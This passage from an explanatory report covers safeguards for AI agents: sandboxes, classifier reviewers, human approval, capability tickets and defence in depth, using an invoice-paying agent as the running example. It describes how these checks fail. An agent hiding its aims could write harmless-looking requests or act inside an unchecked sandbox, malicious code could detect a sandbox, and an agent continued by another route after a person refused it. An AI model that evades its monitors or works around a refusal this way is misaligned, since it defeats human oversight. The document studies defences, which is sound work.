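Caper adds little delay. The sandbox takes about half a second for an approved command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, and the reviewer's median response time hardly changes. The average model cost of a SABER task rises from $0.017 without the report to $0.019 with it. A larger drawback is that the agent safely completed 48.6 percent of SABER tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4 percent with no approval, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

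Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. It could not try out a €640 payment and then reverse it, although a bank's test service could show which account would receive the money. A malicious program could detect the sandbox and run harmlessly until it is elsewhere, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt in this way.

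### Different reviewers, different mistakes

The text of an e-mail can't change a fixed rule, but the rule gives the wrong result every time in a case that its author overlooked. A classifier can handle such cases and doesn't get tired as a human reviewer does, but it may misjudge what the user wanted. Its miss rate also depends heavily on the test. Auto mode missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. It missed 81 percent of unsafe actions in the deliberately ambiguous stress test by Ji and colleagues, where many actions never reached the classifier.

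People can use knowledge that neither rules nor models have, such as that the delivered goods were broken. But they become less careful as the prompts add up, and they can struggle to tell whether a refusal had any effect. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary.

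A model that reviews another model's actions may have the same blind spots. Auto mode's classifier and the agent it checks are usually both Claude models. If both interpret a vague request as consent to delete something, the classifier will approve the agent's mistake. Withholding the agent's explanations prevents it from persuading the classifier, but two models with similar training may still reach the same wrong conclusion. The chance that both fail can then be much higher than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

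Anthropic's main reply is that the realistic alternative is a person who approves 97 percent of prompts, often without reading them. The experiment with paid testers supports this, but it also shows that adding a person does not guarantee an independent check. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, or about 5 percent. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

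The reply is less convincing when the alternative is a person who reads each prompt carefully. Anthropic itself said in March that replacing such a person with auto mode was arguably a step backward, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier also gives little assurance about an agent that is hiding its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks.

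How well human approval works therefore depends a lot on how often the harness requires it. A coding agent may need hundreds of decisions in a session, too many for anyone to consider properly. The invoice agent normally makes five payments a day. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 33 seconds with the best prompt, and at that pace an employee in accounts could review all five payments in under three minutes.

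## Is defence in depth the right way to think about these limits?

An employee who reviews every payment will still occasionally approve a bad one, and a classifier or a fixed rule will also miss some. The usual response is defence in depth, which means using several different safeguards so that others can catch what one misses. This is a sensible way to handle most of the failures described so far. But people can easily overestimate how much protection an extra layer adds, and some layers make a system less safe.

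### From military tactics to reactors and computers

Defence in depth comes from warfare. An enemy finds it harder to defeat a complex defence with many layers than to get through a single barrier (Unified Compliance, *Word of the Day*, 2021). According to EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)*, layers also slow an attack so that defenders can detect it and respond.

Nuclear engineers developed the idea in much more detail. They began by putting several barriers between radioactive material and the environment. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) explains that the barriers also needed protection. Early plants had three levels of defence: cautious design, systems that kept the plant within its normal limits, and safety systems for accidents. After studying severe accidents, including the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979, engineers added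 plans for managing a severe accident inside the plant and for an emergency response outside it.

In computer security, NIST's glossary defines *defense-in-depth* as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to create "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization". Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth* collects other official definitions, including a simpler one from Oman that describes several layers of security that guard against the failure of any single component.

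Neither of those definitions requires the layers to fail independently, but the one used in nuclear safety does. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) quotes a safety principle that calls for "consecutive and independent levels of protection", all of which would have to fail before anyone was harmed. Whether extra layers help depends largely on this independence.

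### Layers that repeat a function and layers that add one

Two checks on the same payment do the same job, so one may catch what the other misses. Other layers do different jobs. Prevention stops a harmful action, containment limits the damage, detection alerts someone, and recovery undoes the damage where possible. For the invoice agent, the rule about payees prevents some bad payments, the daily limit contains the loss, reconciliation detects errors, and a recall may get the money back.

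Layers with different jobs often depend on each other. Physical barriers at a nuclear site, for example, detect or delay an intruder but achieve little unless guards respond. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, therefore does not count them as independent layers. AISI's staff contained their agents within about an hour of detecting them, but the agents had already been active for three days.

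Suppose the company has a separate approver for changes to suppliers' bank details, who misses 10 percent of fraudulent changes. Reconciliation misses 10 percent of the payments that follow, and 20 percent of recalls fail. Staff can only recall a payment they have found, so the company recovers the money only if reconciliation and recall both succeed, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of the time. It therefore loses money in 0.1 × 0.28 = 2.8 percent of fraud attempts, which is 14 times the 0.2 percent we would get by multiplying the three failure rates.

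Filesystem and network isolation also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that restricts which files commands can change. Commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects to approved sites. Without network isolation, an agent misled by injected text could send out sensitive files, such as a developer's server login keys. Without filesystem isolation, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access anyway.

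The pair therefore works differently from two locks on one door, which must both fail to let someone in. If each kind of isolation failed 10 percent of the time, independently, and either failure was enough for a leak, there would be a leak 19 percent of the time. Two locks with the same failure rate would both fail only 1 percent of the time. Anthropic also reports that its sandbox, which uses both kinds of isolation, reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. That should make the remaining prompts easier to take seriously.

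### One cause, several failures

Suppose three layers do repeat a function, and each misses 10 percent of harmful actions. If they fail independently, 0.1 percent of harmful actions get past all three (0.1³ = 0.001).

Suppose instead that a single flaw defeats all three layers in 5 percent of cases, while each layer's overall miss rate stays at 10 percent. In the other 95 percent of cases, each layer misses a share q of harmful actions, where

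0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10,

so q is about 5.3 percent. If the layers fail independently in those cases, the chance that all three miss is 0.05 + 0.95q³, or about 5.01 percent. This is fifty times the first figure, but tests of each layer on its own would find the same 10 percent miss rate in both situations.

This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several layers at once. Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.01 to 5.00 percent. A fourth layer that failed independently of the others would halve that rate, even if it missed half of all harmful actions.

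Nuclear engineers worry about common causes because a fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to control it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* notes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, which followed an earthquake and a tsunami, raised questions about how effective defence in depth was.

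### Why different safeguards miss the same attacks

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently. Two versions that each failed once in a thousand uses would then fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report that in experiments the failures were strongly correlated, so systems built from several versions were much less reliable than hoped, though still much more reliable on average than a single version.

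Failures can be correlated even when the versions share no code, because some inputs are difficult for every version. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to programs that detect attacks. Let θA(x) be the probability that detector A misses attack x, and θB(x) the probability that B misses it. Suppose the two fail independently on any particular attack. The probability that both miss the next, unknown attack is then

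P(both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB),

where QA and QB are the detectors' average miss rates. The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose half of the fraud attempts against the invoice company involve changed bank details, and half involve invoices for goods that never arrived. The company can combine its safeguards in two ways:

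| Safeguards | Misses on changed bank details | Misses on undelivered goods | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar ones | 2% and 2% | 38% and 38% | 7.24% |
| Two complementary ones | 2% and 38% | 38% and 2% | 0.76% |

Each safeguard misses 20 percent of attempts on average, so multiplying the averages would give a combined miss rate of 4 percent for both pairs. The similar pair actually misses almost twice that share, and the complementary pair misses about a fifth of it. A company that buys the two safeguards with the best average scores may therefore get a poor combination.

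Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit that holds even if failures are correlated within each type of attack. Two safeguards cannot both miss a type of attack more often than the better one misses it alone. For the complementary pair, this limit is 2 percent for each type of fraud, and so 2 percent overall. For the similar pair, it is 20 percent. The company needs miss rates for each type of attack to calculate these limits, but Littlewood and Strigini found that published tests of detection systems often gave only averages.

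A company can reduce the overlap between its safeguards in several ways. Running a second reviewing model on a separate server protects against one server failing, but not against both models misreading the same e-mail. A model from another developer may make that less likely, though nobody can say in advance by how much. The company can also choose a safeguard because it is strong where the existing one is weak, such as a check against delivery records to complement a text classifier. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity.

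Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives a rough example of overlapping failures. If auto mode and the testers had failed independently, 9.5 percent of the dangerous commands would have got past both, but 10.4 percent did. The overlap mattered little because the testers missed so many commands anyway.

### What the layers of an agent system share

The layers around an agent may look separate but rely on the same component or person:

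| What the layers share | How it can defeat several of them | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file | The harness and the bank both get a limit in the wrong unit | Enter the bank's limit separately, from the written policy |
| Credential | One stolen key opens both the rules and the logs | Use different keys for each |
| Administrator | One person's misunderstanding affects every rule | Have a second person write the tests |
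| Model family | The agent and its reviewer misread a request the same way | Add a fixed rule or a person with other information |
| Parser, the code that interprets requests | Every check receives the same wrong payee | Compare the approved payee with the bank's record |

A common cause can also affect several agents at once. The 2024 IAEA report warns of a similar problem with small modular reactors, which may share equipment such as a control room. If regulators set limits assuming that only one reactor fails, an event that damages several can have unacceptable consequences outside the site. Similarly, if ten invoice agents run on one harness and a faulty update makes them all misbehave, the company's maximum loss is €200,000 a day instead of €20,000.

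### Four safeguards for the invoice agent

Suppose the company uses payment limits, a separate approver for supplier changes, daily reconciliation and payment recall. Each control helps differently when a rule is wrong, when harm slips through a gap between controls, and when the agent misuses a permission it legitimately holds.

| Safeguard | Wrong rule | Harm between controls | Misused permission |
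|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limits | Cap the loss, unless the limit itself is wrong | Cap the loss | Cap the loss |
| Separate approver | Can catch supplier changes that a loose rule permits | Can block a change to bank details | Doesn't help with duplicate invoices |
| Daily reconciliation | Can reveal payments above the intended limit | Can reveal instalments and changed accounts | Can reveal duplicates if staff have delivery records |
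| Payment recall | May recover money | May recover money | May recover money |

The payment limits work against the widest range of causes because they don't depend on recognising what went wrong. But they let the agent lose up to €20,000 a day, so the company also needs safeguards that reduce how often a loss occurs and how long it continues.

The other safeguards are useful only if they rely on information that the agent can't change. The approver should confirm new bank details by calling the number in the supplier's original contract, because the agent can edit the phone number in the supplier's record. Reconciliation won't catch a payment to a fraudster's account if staff compare the bank statement with the current supplier list, because the list will contain that account too. They should compare the statement with the bank details that the approver last confirmed.

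Otherwise, the company may not discover the fraud until the real supplier complains about unpaid invoices. If that takes 30 days, the maximum loss rises to €600,000, and the fraudster will probably have moved the money before anyone tries to recall it. The company can't recall leaked information, so there it has to rely more on prevention and containment.

### The case against adding layers

People have to build, configure and maintain every layer, and they can make mistakes. Wool's firewall studies found more errors in more complex rule sets. Red Hat, which sells software for running agents, describes an agent that used a broad credential to charge $4,000 to the wrong customer's account. Its proposed remedy includes a gateway that checks each agent's identity and limits which tools the agent can use. But Red Hat acknowledges that the connection to tools uses the developer's credentials by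 default, that these are often too broad for an agent, and that a company has to configure narrower access. A company that installs the gateway and keeps this default still has the original problem, and has one more component to maintain.

A new layer can also give attackers another way in. Suppose a reviewing service cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 2 percent to 1 percent, but needs its own credential for the bank. If attackers can misuse that credential in 2 percent of attempts, about 3 percent of attacks succeed. A test that measured only how many attacks the service stops would miss this increase.

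Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, having 13 servers multiplies the work. But if corrupting the data on one server can subvert the whole set, the attacker has 13 targets and needs to succeed with only one. The company can avoid much of this risk by letting a safeguard refuse actions but not perform them. A reviewer without a bank credential might wrongly block payments, but it can't send money.

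Adding layers also increases wrongful blocks. If three layers each independently block 5 percent of legitimate actions, and an action must pass all three, together they block 14 percent. Employees who lose that much work may start asking for exceptions, which bring back some of the risk the layers were meant to remove.

Layers can also create false confidence. An approver who sees that a classifier has already passed a payment may check it less carefully, while the company assumes the two checks were independent. Littlewood and Strigini quote designers who claimed their system was not susceptible to common-mode failures because it supported different programming languages and platforms. They point out that this describes what the designers intended, not how well the system works. A company can get better evidence by switching off one safeguard in a test environment and measuring what the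 others catch.

According to the 1996 IAEA report, having several elements of defence does not justify continuing to operate a nuclear plant without one of them. By the same rule, if the invoice company suspends reconciliation during a holiday, it should stop the agent or lower its limits until the staff return.

The most serious objection is that layers can become an excuse for giving an agent a permission it never needed. An approver, a classifier and daily reconciliation would catch many, but not all, of the fraudulent changes to bank details made through the invoice agent's records tool. If the company limited the tool to addresses and phone numbers, the agent could not use it to change bank details at all. The IAEA's advisers likewise put prevention first in nuclear safety, because it is generally more effective and more predictable than limiting the consequences of an accident.

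### Do capabilities replace layers?

Capability-based design denies permission by default. A program can use only the objects for which it holds capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that would have protected the billing file from Hardy's compiler. The operating system FreeBSD has such a mode, in which a program cannot look up files by name and can use only references it already holds or receives from another program.

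The web version of Claude Code applies a similar idea to code repositories. The real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox, and the agent's software uses a more limited credential to connect to a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is uploading code only to the permitted branch, and then adds the real credential. An attacker who gains control of the code inside the sandbox therefore can't steal the real credential from it.

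A one-time permission for each purchase order is a ticket of this kind, and it would stop the duplicate invoice. If five orders of €640 were outstanding, the agent could pay at most €3,200 until the company issued more tickets, compared with €20,000 a day under the general limit. This would also be easier to check than a long list of exceptions.

But somebody still has to decide which tickets to issue. If a fraudster has already changed the supplier's bank details, the company may issue a ticket for the wrong account. The agent can also use a correct ticket to pay for goods that arrived broken, and the software that checks the tickets may have a bug. Capabilities are therefore one strong layer of prevention and containment, but the company still needs detection and recovery. They also make reconciliation easier, because staff can compare five payments with five orders.

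A second independent layer is not always possible. In a nuclear plant, engineers can't add independent layers of defence against the sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, so they choose its materials carefully, add safety margins and inspect it regularly. The software that issues and checks an agent's tickets needs similar care if every other safeguard depends on it. This is a good reason to keep that software small enough to verify, as Anderson recommended for the reference monitor.

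### What official guidance recommends

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, follows a defence-in-depth model. It groups research into risk assessment, safer development, control after deployment, and societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse. The contributors made resilience a separate area in this edition because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

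A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, starting with least privilege. Others include keeping auditable records, testing against attacks, monitoring agents as they work, and the ability to stop an agent and reverse its actions. It calls for defence in depth partly because no single organisation controls the whole system. For example, the company that deploys an agent may choose its permissions, while a cloud provider isolates the computer it runs on. The companion report does not cover the broader risk from agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue misaligned goals.

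Government guidance contains many of the same recommendations. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks developers to limit each agent's tools and asks organisations to require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology advises organisations to enforce least privilege and prohibit agents from using administrator privileges. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems and override their outputs.

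Independence between safeguards gets less attention. It is not one of the ten principles, though the companion report recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent and that developers consider how shared components could cause correlated failures. The Singapore authority also recommends running critical safeguards, such as kill switches, on a separate control system that the agent cannot tamper with. These measures protect the safeguards from the agent, but a company could still have one administrator set every limit from the same file.

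The nuclear industry has had a similar difficulty, even with independence written into its principles. More than 25 years after the IAEA's advisers set out their approach, their successors concluded in the 2024 report that defence in depth was still valid. But they found that plants needed more independence and diversity between the levels of defence, and better measures for limiting harm when prevention fails.
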